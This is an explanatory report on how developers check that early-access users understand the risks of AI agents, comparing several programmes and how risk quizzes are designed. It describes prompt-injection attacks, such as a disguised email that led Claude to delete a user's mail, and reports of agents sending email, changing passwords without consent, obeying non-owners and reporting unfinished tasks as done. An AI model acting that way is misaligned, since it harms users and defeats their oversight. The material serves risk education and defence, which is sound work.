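# Checking whether users understand the risks of early-access AI systems

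## Early access and what there is to understand

An early access programme lets selected or self-selected users run an AI system before its general release, or before its developer has finished testing it. These users encounter the system's failures at about the same time as the developer does, and sometimes sooner. A click or a signature can record that they agreed to this, but it does not show whether they understood what they were agreeing to. A developer who wants to know has to gather evidence. A comprehension check is any procedure, such as a quiz, that gathers evidence of understanding beyond the user's own statement. A developer can also make the check a gate, withholding access until the user passes.

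Developers run early access programmes largely because they cannot reproduce ordinary use in-house. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic began letting 1,000 subscribers try an extension through which its Claude model could click, type and fill in forms in their own browsers. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, explained that internal testing could not replicate the requests people make, the websites they visit and the ways malicious content reaches them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a more general case for releasing in stages, which lets a developer fix problems as they turn up and gain confidence in the system before a wider audience gets it. Anthropic released the extension in this way, opening it to every paid plan in August 2026 (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). A programme whose users met only well-understood failures would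 teach the developer very little, so some exposure to unexpected failures is part of the design.

### Kinds of programme

Researchers usually describe release as a matter of degree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises two of the standard accounts. Solaiman's gradient runs from fully closed systems, through staged release and hosted access, to fully open ones. In Shevlane's "structured access", the developer offers capabilities through an interface that it can monitor and shut off. Early access falls in the middle of Solaiman's gradient and takes several forms.

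A research preview is open to a fairly broad group and labeled as unfinished. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) reserves the term for features that are at an earlier stage than betas and more likely to change, and tells users of both to expect uneven performance and reliability. An invite-only trial admits fewer people. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) reports that before Claude Opus 4.6 launched, a small group of customers spent a few days running their own workloads on the model to find out where it broke. Choosing the group is difficult, and *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that a developer who selects people by field of expertise may miss contributions that nobody foresaw.

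With vetted access, the system may be finished, but the developer limits a dangerous capability to approved users. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests classifiers that recognise requests for dual-use cyber capabilities, which serve attackers as well as defenders, and allow those requests only from authorised people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that such a check can wait until someone tries to use the restricted capability, so the developer can give the rest of the model to many more people.

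The remaining form is supervised use of unfinished automation, where the system acts and a person watches, ready to take over. Driver assistance in cars is a familiar example. Browser agents divide the work in a similar way, and this arrangement can continue after the preview ends. Under Anthropic's current user guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, users are responsible for every action Claude takes in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and sent messages. But the default setting in the extension's main side panel lets Claude approve actions it assesses as lower-risk, and users who want to review each action have to change the setting.

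These forms overlap. The Chrome pilot was a research preview with a waitlist, and it also relied on supervision.

### Two purposes of checking users

Checks on applicants to an early-access programme can keep out people who would misuse the system. They can also make sure that the people admitted know how the system may affect them, or affect others through their use of it.

Vetted access mostly serves the first purpose. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access to advanced cyber capabilities "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Users reach higher tiers of access by authenticating themselves as legitimate defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also asks applicants to a related programme for identification and a professional use case (*Request Daybreak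 Access*), and presents both as ways to reduce misuse.

Evidence of this kind helps establish who people are and what they want, but is almost no help in judging what they understand. A security engineer with impeccable credentials may not know that the model could damage the server she asked it to examine, and a thief might score full marks on a quiz about the model's failures. Screening users can also conflict with informing them, since a detailed account of how an attack gets past the safeguards helps an honest user to recognise one and a dishonest user to write one.

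Anthropic's pilot shows how a programme can rely on users understanding the risks without checking that they do. The company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. These criteria are a sensible way to limit harm to users, but people can judge whether they meet them only if they already have a fair idea of what the extension might do.

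Since nobody fully understands these systems, it is fair to ask how much users need to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) address this question for developers in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about work that AI largely produced, and that development of the work stop if the people responsible cannot explain it. They argue that approval without comprehension is "meaningless", but the depth they require varies by subject. Researchers should know a contribution's design thoroughly and have good familiarity with its findings, but they need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, which would exceed what the industry itself understands. It seems reasonable to ask still less of users. Someone with an agent in their inbox does not need to be able to explain why it makes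 mistakes, provided they know what it can access, what may go wrong and what to do if something does.

### Four levels of evidence about a user

Suppose a developer wants users of an email agent to understand the risk that an incoming message may contain hidden instructions that the agent will obey. The developer could have any of four levels of evidence that they do.

The weakest of the four kinds of evidence that a user understands a risk is that the developer disclosed it, for example in a warning on the sign-up page, since the user may never have seen it. Acknowledgement is stronger. The user clicks, signs or types a reply to say that they understand or accept the risk, but nothing tests whether they do. Recall is stronger again. Some time later, without the text in view, the user can explain that an email may contain instructions the agent will follow. The strongest evidence is that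 the user can apply the warning to a new case. For example, a user who was warned only about emails recognises the same danger when they are about to have the agent summarise a document shared by a stranger.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires manufacturers to test whether ordinary consumers understand the label of a nonprescription medicine. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) defines such a study as one that assesses how well consumers understand the label and then apply it to decisions in a hypothetical situation. One of its sample questions describes an eight-year-old boy who weighs 52 pounds and asks how many teaspoons his mother should give him. To answer, a person has to use the dosing directions, not just remember a warning. Another question asks whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. Someone guessing would have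 a 50% chance of being right, so the agency wants an open-ended question to follow it.

Applying a warning to oneself is harder than applying it to an invented person. In what the FDA calls self-selection studies, consumers have to apply the label to their own medical situation. Whoever invents a patient has already picked out the relevant facts, but a real person has to notice which facts about themselves matter. Similarly, a user of the email agent may answer correctly about a fictional office worker and never think of the password-reset links in their own inbox.

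A person can reach a higher level without reaching the ones below it. Someone who has used similar agents for a year may handle the new case well without recalling the warning, and that is good enough for safety. Reaching the top level also does not determine how someone will act. The FDA cautions that label comprehension data do not predict what consumers do with a drug, and it relies on separate studies of actual use for that.

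### Known, unmeasured and unforeseen failures

So far the example has been a risk that the developer can describe. Less is known about many of the things that could go wrong with a personal agent that reads a user's inbox, drafts replies, and can send and delete email.

A known failure is a kind that people have observed and whose frequency they have estimated. The hidden-instruction attack, or prompt injection, is the best example for such an agent. In one test before the Chrome pilot, an email disguised as an employer's notice contained instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

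Even a figure like 11.2% takes some care to understand. It is the share of deliberate attacks in one test set that succeeded. How often something goes wrong for a given user also depends on how often anyone attacks that user, which the test did not measure. The figure also goes out of date. By August 2026, no attack in an evaluation dating from the pilot succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic replaced it with a harder one. In the harder evaluation, before any additional safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another recent model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic made all of these measurements on its own products. To understand any of these figures, a user needs to know which model, test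 and safeguards it applies to.

An unmeasured failure is one that people recognise but whose frequency nobody knows. For instance, the email agent may misuse access that its user gave it, with no attacker involved. In *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, Kumari relays reports from Meta, whose employees were testing a personal agent called Hatch. After accessing one employee's Gmail, Hatch reportedly changed the password for that person's account on a health-tracking website without consent. It also reportedly sent an email without permission. Incidents like these show that the failure happens, but nobody can calculate its rate without also counting the tasks that went well.

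Users can learn how often an agent fails only after someone has measured it. Earlier case studies of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install and configure themselves, found that it obeyed people other than its owner, disclosed sensitive information and reported unfinished tasks as done. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) then counted the same kinds of failure on fixed tasks with matched controls. By the paper's measure, OpenClaw kept the user's trust on 74% of the shared "trap" runs, compared with 94% for Fo, an agent running under the researchers' own instructions. The 74% figure applies only to those tasks and to OpenClaw as installed.

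An unforeseen failure is one that neither the developer nor the user has thought of. Nobody can give a current example, so examples have to come from past surprises. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in which the software compressed the agent's context, the text it works from, and silently dropped the safety constraints. The agent then deleted the user's entire inbox without any confirmation step. Some engineer may have worried about this beforehand, but a user relying on those constraints would have had little reason to expect them to disappear.

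The inbox was deleted, as in Anthropic's test, but the user would have needed to know something quite different. Studying prompt injection and keeping the agent away from strangers' messages would not have protected anyone from the compression fault. A user with a backup could have recovered in both cases.

A failure's classification also changes over time. Once somebody has described the compression fault, it moves from unforeseen to unmeasured. A new model can make a measured failure unmeasured again, because the old rate may not apply to it.

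### Understanding what remains unknown

A developer may want users to understand that much about the system is still unknown. This can mean two rather different things.

Understanding the risks can mean knowing which real-world tasks, settings and users the developer's tests did not cover. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency that is now under revision, calls for documenting the risks that will not or cannot be measured, and the limits on generalising beyond the conditions of development. Such documentation gives users specific facts to learn. For example, the attack rates for the Chrome pilot came from tests of deliberate attacks in the extension's autonomous mode, so they do not measure how often Claude would misread an honest request. A programme can ask users about such gaps and mark their answers right or wrong.

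It can also mean expecting surprises and preparing for them. Medical research has a formal version of this. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires researchers to tell trial participants, when appropriate, that a treatment may involve "currently unforeseeable" risks. The revised federal rule on research with human subjects includes the same element, according to a University of Michigan checklist. A participant can repeat this warning perfectly and still be no better prepared to act on it, because it doesn't identify anything to watch for.

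The precautions users take are better evidence that they understand the risks than their ability to repeat warnings. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes OpenClaw users who limited what the agent could access when they installed it, before giving it any task. One put it on a rented server so that it could not reach their files. A limit like that works even against failures nobody has identified. Anthropic similarly recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. It also tells users to stop the task if Claude suddenly changes the subject or opens unexpected websites. But those are signs of prompt injection, and an agent that lost its constraints when its context was compressed might show neither before it began deleting data. Some of the preparation is the developer's responsibility, and NIST wants systems that can fail safely when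 pushed beyond their limits.

People can have either sort of understanding without the other. One user may know the test coverage in detail and still give the agent the only copy of ten years of correspondence. Another may have read none of the documentation but back everything up out of habit. If users were checked only on their knowledge of coverage, the first would pass and the second would fail.

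How hard it is for an access programme to check a user's understanding depends on the kind of failure. For a known failure, the developer can compare the user's answers with the correct ones. For an unmeasured failure, a correct answer includes the fact that nobody knows how often it happens, so a user who gives a confident figure has misunderstood. Nobody can write a question about an unforeseen failure.

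## What AI access programmes ask of their users

The programmes described here mostly ask users for things like a confirmation, agreement to terms, or proof of identity. These are easier to give than answers to a quiz about failures, which none of the programmes requires. The programmes differ a good deal in what they tell people first, and also in who has to answer, since the person who accepts the risk is often not the only user.

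### OpenClaw's set-up prompt

OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install themselves, has no admissions process. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 its code repository had about 388,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Since anyone can download it, the set-up program is the obvious place to warn new users.

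OpenClaw's set-up program first displays a warning of about fifteen lines, according to a copy of its code on the sharing site Hugging Face. The developers warn that OpenClaw is a hobby project still in beta, that it can read files and run actions if users enable its tools, and that "a bad prompt can trick it into doing unsafe things". They tell anyone who is not comfortable with basic security and access control not to run it. They also recommend precautions, such as keeping secrets out of files the agent can reach, and link to a security page marked "Must read". The program then asks users to confirm that they accept the risk: "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?"

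The preselected answer is No, which cancels the set-up. This is a good design because someone who presses Enter at every step ends up without an agent, so anyone who gets through must at least have noticed the question. The choice seems deliberate, since the same program preselects Yes when it offers to install a minor command-line convenience. But a Yes is only an acknowledgement, despite the words "I understand". The user can give it without reading any of the fifteen lines, and the program does not check whether they opened the "Must read" link.

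The warning says little more about prompt injection than "a bad prompt", which even a careful newcomer might reasonably take to mean something they type themselves, when the danger is an email from a stranger. OpenClaw's documentation is franker. Its developers call the software "both a product and an experiment", admit that no set-up is perfectly secure, and advise people to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. Users who follow the link from the warning have to click through to other pages for much of this material, because OpenClaw has moved it.

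The question also appears before the user has picked a model, connected any messaging accounts or added any skills, so people accept the risk before making most of the choices that determine how large it is. In OpenClaw's Mac app, the security notice is the third step, and the requests for access to the microphone, camera and screen recording are the fifth. Someone who answers Yes intending to experiment on an empty laptop may connect their main inbox soon afterwards, and the set-up program will not repeat the question.

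Some installations skip the question. The prompt dates from version 2026.1.15, when the project was still called Clawdbot. Clawdbot's *feat* (2026), the code change that introduced it, also added an "accept-risk" option for unattended installations. Without this option, an unattended installation stops with an error message that links to the security documentation and then gives the command to get past the error. An administrator who writes a script for installing on fifty machines therefore accepts the risk once, and the people who use those machines may never see the warning.

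The developers soon changed what users had to affirm. OpenClaw (2026) listed a clearer security notice among the changes in version 2026.2.25, and a mirror of the repository preserves the edit, OpenClaw's *docs* change, with the old and new wording. In the new prompt, users confirm they understand that OpenClaw is "personal-by-default" and that sharing it with other people "requires lock-down". The preselected answer is still No. The developers also added several lines about sharing to the warning above the prompt, including that everyone who can message the same agent shares its authority to use tools.

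This refers to a real weakness. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, warns that once someone connects OpenClaw to a shared channel such as Slack, it may accept instructions from any participant without further authentication. The new wording is specific enough for a developer to detect when someone has misunderstood it, which is almost impossible with "powerful and inherently risky". A person who accepts the new statement and then adds the agent to a family group chat has plainly missed the point. A developer could also turn the statement into a question with a right answer, such as who in the chat can now tell the agent to send a file.

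The new prompt also drops the word "risky", and a person who lives alone and uses the agent only for their own email now has to affirm a statement about an arrangement they do not have. The warning about bad prompts remains in the text above, but users can agree to the new prompt without agreeing to that warning. The phrasing is also hard for a beginner, who may not know what "lock-down" would involve.

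According to Clawspiral's *OpenClaw 2026.4.1-beta.1 Pre-Release* (2026), a post on a site that follows the project, the developers restyled the set-up disclaimer in April with a yellow banner, headings and checklists. That may get more people to read it, but a Yes still doesn't show whether the user has. OpenClaw's *Release notes* describe a more important change. After one upgrade, agents with the relevant tools could by default read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. The developers advised people who run several agents on one installation to review their settings before upgrading. Anyone who had already accepted the set-up warning had done so under the old default, and would have needed to read the release notes to learn of the change.

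Shea-Blymyer, a security expert whom Goldman (2026) quotes in *Fortune*, suggested that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw unless they wished to be the subject of security research. The developers similarly warn people without security skills not to run it. But they leave each person to judge their own skills, and those who know least about access control are poorly placed to notice that they know too little.

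### Experimental agents in Windows

Microsoft makes users take more steps before they can use Copilot Actions, an agent that can organise files, schedule meetings and send email. Microsoft began releasing it in late 2025 to Windows Insiders, who sign up to try unfinished versions of Windows. A Windows setting gives such agents a separate account and workspace on the computer. According to Microsoft's support page for the setting, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), it is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on. Turning it on enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

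Microsoft's support page describes the danger much better than OpenClaw's set-up warning does. Microsoft tells readers that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Knowing the source and effects of an attack is most of what readers would need to recognise one. Microsoft then recommends that they read the information and "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer".

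TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* relays complaints about that sentence from Windows Latest and PC Gamer, and reports that Microsoft added the advice when it revised the page. The article calls the sentence the most sinister in the page's security material, and asks whether it is a get-out clause that leaves users to weigh the risks by poring over documents. It also acknowledges that Copilot Actions was an experiment, that people who sign up for experiments should expect some danger, and that the separation between the agent's account and the user's looked thorough. The writer still worried about what would happen when agents reached the finished version of Windows.

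The defence is fair for the Insiders themselves, since they volunteered and a company that knows of a danger ought to disclose it. But the argument from volunteering does not cover a partner or child who uses the same computer after an administrator has turned the setting on. Whatever the legal effect of the advice, Microsoft also cannot observe whether an administrator understands the risks as advised, because the switch would be in the same position whether or not they had read the page.

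Microsoft later gets somewhat better evidence of whether users understand the risks. In the first version, turning on the setting gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, and users had to turn the setting off to withdraw that access. In newer test builds, Windows by default asks for consent when an agent requests the files. The user can give a particular agent permanent access, have Windows ask every time, or refuse access altogether.

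A request like this arrives when the user has a particular task in mind and particular files at stake. Someone who refuses because their tax records are in Documents has applied the warning to their own case, which is the highest of the four levels of evidence. But Windows receives only the choice, not the reason, so an approval might come from a person who checked the folders first or from one who approves everything. Each option also covers all six folders together, so a user who wants help with photographs may have to expose their documents as well.

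Microsoft follows a similar pattern with Scout, a desktop agent in preview that can run commands, control a browser and manage a user's email and calendar. To get early access, people must join the company's Frontier preview programme and accept its terms. Scout then asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams, although it can also run prompts in the background on a schedule. Accepting the terms shows only that users have acknowledged them. Any better evidence that they understand the risks has to come from how they respond to the approval requests, and Microsoft's description of the preview does not mention using the requests for this purpose.

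### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak asks far more of applicants, but about different things. Once users are approved, OpenAI's models refuse fewer of their requests for defensive security work. Daybreak Red, the more permissive of the two tiers, adds specialised cyber models. The approach began as a pilot, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced in February as an "identity and trust-based framework" for putting these capabilities in the right hands.

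Under the current procedure on OpenAI's Daybreak help page, individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work it wants to do, and for any information needed to verify the organisation. It then considers identity, trust, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A purchase does not guarantee approval. Users must agree to a Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids compromising systems with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. After approval, the extra access stays off until an administrator enables it, and in the Codex app the user must also switch it on.

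The help page does not mention a test of understanding, and it says little about how the models fail. Its list of limitations concerns the terms of access. For example, Daybreak does not remove every safeguard, and it does not authorise anyone to test systems without permission. OpenAI may well cover the models' failures in other documents, but applicants do not have to show that they have read them.

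An applicant's description of their planned work may reveal a misunderstanding, which a click cannot do. If a consultant wrote that they planned to scan other companies' websites for weaknesses and offer to fix them, a reviewer could see that they had not grasped the rule about authorisation. This would be evidence at the level of application, although it concerns OpenAI's rules and not the models' behaviour. Applicants can also easily fake understanding, since the help page describes the kind of work OpenAI wants to support.

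A single approval can also cover many people. An organisation applies once, and its administrators then decide which employees and projects get access. The engineer who runs the model may not have been involved in the application.

In a TechRadar opinion piece for security buyers, an engineer who contributes to AI security standards makes a related complaint about restricted cyber programmes in general. The engineer argues that a waitlist determines who gets access but doesn't establish whether that access is safe to use, and proposes that customers run an acceptance test on themselves before connecting the system to real data. For example, a company should be able to trace every route into the model's environment and know what code and logs will leave its network. It should also be able to cut off access within a set time, with one named person authorised to do so.

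Answering these questions properly requires a good understanding of the system and how the organisation would use it, so the proposal comes closer to a comprehension check than anything in Daybreak's application. But customers mark their own answers, and a company eager to start has an incentive to mark them generously. A developer could ask for the answers before granting access, though it would then have to read them.

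### Instinct and its testers

Instinct is a personal assistant that people text or call. *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026) describes it as invite-only. Its developer, Spear Street Technology, connects it to users' email, messages and calendars, and to audio, location and screen data. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, describes terms of service that give the company a broad, perpetual licence to use people's material to train AI models. The assistant can also capture screen recordings and keyboard input.

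Testers praised Instinct's performance, but some were soon alarmed. According to SC Media, one user found that it had sent an email on their behalf without their consent. Others reported that it was easy to phish, and that it had kept and summarised emails after they revoked its access. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Accounts differ on what Instinct did after users revoked its access. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the assistant as continuing to access inboxes. SC Media reports that it retained emails, which could mean only that it kept copies it already had. Retention is the safer reading, because SC Media's account is closer to the original reporting and the OECD labels its own summary as AI-generated. The difference matters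 to users because changing their password or disconnecting the account from the email provider's side could stop continued access, but would not retrieve copies the assistant had kept.

Either way, the episode shows that a comprehension check based on a system's documentation can miss risks that the documentation omits or gets wrong. Suppose Spear Street had asked its testers how to stop Instinct from using their email, and had marked "revoke its access" as correct. The testers who later complained would probably have passed. They had sensibly taken that step, but they lacked a fact about the software that the developer may not have told them, or may not have known.

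The licence, by contrast, was in the terms all along. Testers who objected to it may have accepted the terms without reading them, or may have read and disliked them but accepted them to get early access. The company could not tell which from a record of acceptance. SC Media's account does not mention any quiz or explanation before access, but it is a short news item, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

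### The programmes compared

The table compares these programmes on the four levels of evidence: disclosure, acknowledgement, recall and application to a new case. It also includes Anthropic's 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome.

| Programme | What users are told | What they must do | Evidence that they understand the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, guided set-up | A short warning about tools, bad prompts and precautions | Change a preselected No to Yes | Acknowledgement |
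| Clawdbot (now OpenClaw), unattended installation | A link to the security documentation, if the installation stops with an error | Include the "accept-risk" option in the command | Acknowledgement by whoever wrote the command |
| Microsoft, agents in Windows | How prompt injection works and what it can do | Have an administrator turn on the setting, then answer requests for folder access | Disclosure, with later choices that may reflect understanding |
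| Microsoft Scout | What the agent can do and when it asks for approval | Join the preview programme and accept its terms | Acknowledgement of the terms |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Which uses are allowed and what access includes | Pass a review and agree to the Cyber Abuse Policy | Acknowledgement of the rules on use |
| Instinct, as described by SC Media | Terms covering data use and training | Get an invitation and use the assistant under those terms | Disclosure of the terms |
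| Claude for Chrome pilot | Attack rates and a description of suitable testers | Join a waitlist and judge their own suitability | Disclosure |

None of these programmes, as their developers or the press describe them, requires users to recall a risk or apply a warning to a new case before they get access. Other developers may require this, but these programmes cover two of the largest AI developers, a major operating system and one of the most popular open-source agents, so a test of understanding is not a standard condition of early access.

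Programmes that demand more effort from users don't reliably learn more about whether those users understand the risks. Daybreak's review is by far the most demanding procedure in the table and OpenClaw's prompt takes a second, but neither shows the developer whether a user knows how the system fails. An applicant who has spent a week getting approval might even assume that the vetting has made the system safe for them to use.

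Several developers do check whether users have taken precautions. OpenAI verifies that an organisation has the required security set-up before letting it use GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models in Daybreak. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, OpenClaw's guided set-up now stops any network installation that would expose the agent without authentication. This gives a user who has never heard of authentication the same protection as an expert. Blocking a danger that software can detect is surely better than testing people on it.

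Other precautions depend on the user. In its guide to a hands-on OpenClaw lab, NVIDIA tells participants to work on a clean or isolated machine and never to connect personal, confidential or production accounts. Staff at an event can see on screen whether someone has logged in to their real inbox, but a developer usually cannot check this when users are at home. Software may also have trouble telling a test account from a personal one.

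OpenClaw's security audit is a command that looks for dangerous settings, such as one that lets others reach the agent over the network without a password. A further option fixes some of the problems automatically. The set-up warning recommends running the audit regularly. A clean result is good evidence that the audit found none of the faults it looks for, but much weaker evidence that the user understands the risks. The user may have let the program make the changes without learning what was wrong, and could undo them the next time a setting is inconvenient.

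## Writing the questions and setting the pass mark

None of those programmes requires a quiz about failures, so a developer who wanted one would probably have to write it. Multiple choice is the obvious format, because software can mark it and any number of applicants can take it. But multiple-choice questions are easy to write badly, and people can pass a poor quiz through luck or common sense, or by always choosing the option that sounds most careful. Teachers and drug regulators have dealt with these problems for decades, and a developer can use most of their methods.

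### Choosing what to ask

A developer can start from the list of known failures, but most of what it knows about them does not belong in a quiz. The FDA advises manufacturers who test drug labels to decide in advance which messages have the greatest clinical consequence for the consumer, and to build the study around those. For an access programme, a reasonable equivalent is to ask whether knowing a fact would change what a user does.

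Each question should test knowledge that would change how someone uses the system, and many tempting questions don't. A user who knows that an email agent may follow instructions in an incoming email has a reason to withdraw its permission to send, and one who knows that the agent may delete messages without asking has a reason to keep a backup. Users don't need to know the term "prompt injection" to protect themselves. They also don't need to remember that 11.2% of test attacks succeeded, because someone who remembers "about one in ten" will set up the agent in much the same way.

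The list of objectives should be short. Whitcup and LaMattina, of a New York firm that runs label studies, warn manufacturers against setting too many, since each one is another chance to fail. Each added question likewise gives a person taking a quiz another chance to fail.

### Finding the wrong answers

Developers who invent the wrong answers alone tend to write ones that nobody would choose. Cetnar, Besemer and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education*, describe a better method, used for concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong answers are mistakes that real students make. The test's writers first find those mistakes by asking open questions of people like those who will take the test. Interviewers follow a fixed structure and do not help, since a hint could hide a mistake. They also ask for the reasoning behind correct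 answers, because people can be right for the wrong reasons.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, did something similar with 20 people who used Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants thought aloud as they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip, then explained why they thought Copilot had given them that information. Many believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed. They also tended to treat a citation as proof that an answer was accurate, and often saw no need to open it. One person who asked about the drawbacks of thyme followed a citation to a site that had "thyme" in its web address but was about talking to people in distress.

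Beliefs like these are easy to turn into wrong answer options. A question might ask what a user can conclude when the assistant cites a hospital's website, and offer "the hospital's page supports the answer" as one option.

The most common belief in the study was that Copilot works like a search engine. Seymour and colleagues point out that this is surprisingly close to the truth, since Copilot grounds its replies in web search results. It would therefore be a poor choice for a wrong answer on a test, because users who picked it would lose marks for a roughly correct belief.

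The 20 participants came from one London university, 17 of them were women, and they used Copilot to find information and make plans, not to have it act on their behalf. The study is therefore useful for finding possible misconceptions, but not for estimating how common they are. The developer of an email agent would need to do its own interviews. If it collected many written answers, software could help sort them. Shin, Guo and Gierl (2019), in *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, identified 22 plausible misconceptions in 1,515 written answers to one biology question, using a statistical method that groups texts by topic.

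### Two questions about the same risk

Both questions below concern an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. The questions and the misconceptions are invented, and interviews would have to confirm that users hold these misconceptions. The wrong answers in each row are based on the same mistaken belief.

| | Recall item | Scenario item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What may happen if an incoming email contains instructions for the agent? | Dana's agent can read, send and delete her email. While she is on holiday, she wants it only to summarise what arrives. What should she do before she leaves? |
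| Right answer | The agent may follow them as if they came from you | Turn off its permission to send and delete |
| Belief that the agent obeys only its owner | It ignores them, because it takes instructions only from you | Nothing, because it will do only what she asked |
| Belief that an unopened email is harmless | It follows them only if you open the email | Avoid opening suspicious emails while she is away |
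| Belief that an attacker must first break into the account | It follows them only if the sender has your password | Choose a stronger password for her email account |

Anyone who has just read the warning can answer the recall item by matching its words. The scenario never mentions instructions in emails, so the user has to think of the danger and work out how to limit it. A user could easily get the recall item right and still leave every permission switched on while on holiday.

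Someone who has never heard of the attack might still answer the scenario item correctly because restricting software sounds prudent. Open-ended follow-up questions, as used in label studies, can reveal such answers. Whitcup and LaMattina report that these questions also show that some people who answered wrongly had understood the label but had an idiosyncratic reason for their answer. A developer could hardly follow up with every applicant, but could do so with a pilot group.

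It also helps to include a few questions where the cautious answer is wrong, so that applicants cannot pass by picking the most restrictive option every time. Suppose Dana receives an email containing hidden instructions, but her agent has no access to her email and she has not shown it the message. The instructions cannot reach the agent, so an applicant who says she must disconnect it at once has misunderstood how the attack works.

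### Piloting

Once the questions are written, Cetnar and colleagues recommend another round of interviews to check that people interpret them as intended. The developer can then try the quiz on two groups, only one of which has read the risk information.

It is essential to include a group that has not read the risk information. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, undergraduates who took the reading section of the US college admission test without its passages still scored well above chance. Those who did well also tended to have higher verbal scores, so the questions were measuring much more than comprehension of the text. A quiz about AI risks is probably at least as easy to answer without reading the material, because most adults can guess that an email from a stranger might be dangerous.

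Suppose that 92% of people answer a four-option question correctly without reading the information and 95% do so after reading it (these and the following figures are invented). The developer should normally drop this question, because the answers give almost no evidence of whether an applicant has read or understood the information. If the share of correct answers rises from 35% to 85%, the question is worth keeping. If it rises only from 30% to 40%, either the question or the information is unclear.

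Before dropping an item, the developer should find out why people answer it correctly without reading the material. The wrong answers may be too implausible. *Nonfunctional distractor analysis* explains that exam researchers call a wrong answer non-functional if fewer than 5% of candidates choose it. The developer can fix this by writing a more plausible one. Alternatively, people may already know the fact. Designers of reading tests can avoid this problem by using obscure facts. *How efficient is translation in language testing?* describes a test that does this and also removes each text before the questions appear. A risk quiz can also remove the text first, but it has to ask about whatever matters most, even if people already know it. If people in the pilot answer correctly because they already understand the risk, that is good for their safety, and the developer might keep the question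 if later applicants are likely to know less.

Standard advice on question difficulty also needs some adjustment. *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* gives 30% to 70% of students answering correctly as the recommended range for an item. That range suits an exam meant to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. A developer checking whether users understand the risks would want nearly everyone to answer correctly after reading about them, and would look mainly at how much reading improves the answers. Checking whether people with high overall scores miss a particular question is still useful, since the wording may be at fault.

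Readers may also do badly because of the risk information itself. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested how much presentation matters with 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. They read about one system in a full impact assessment report and the other on a card with similar content in a shorter, more visual form. After reading each description, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

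Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used. They gave high marks to emails that were specific to the system and drew on its risks, benefits, data and safeguards. Emails written from the card averaged 3.33, while those written from the report averaged 2.12. People in all three groups also finished faster with the card. Email quality did not differ significantly with participants' self-rated expertise, which is a reason to require a check even for applicants who say they know the field.

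The emails show whether people can use information to make an argument, which is closer to application than to recall, but not what they would remember a week later. The raters belonged to the team that designed the card, although they did not know which emails were based on it. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a developer with disappointing quiz results should try rewriting the information before concluding that its applicants are careless.

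### Passing by guesswork

Suppose that the finished quiz has six questions and a pass mark of five. An applicant who guesses every answer can pass by getting exactly five right or all six. With four equally tempting options, the chance is

6 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁶ = 19/4,096, or 0.46%.

With true/false questions it is

6 × (1/2)⁶ + (1/2)⁶ = 7/64, or 10.9%.

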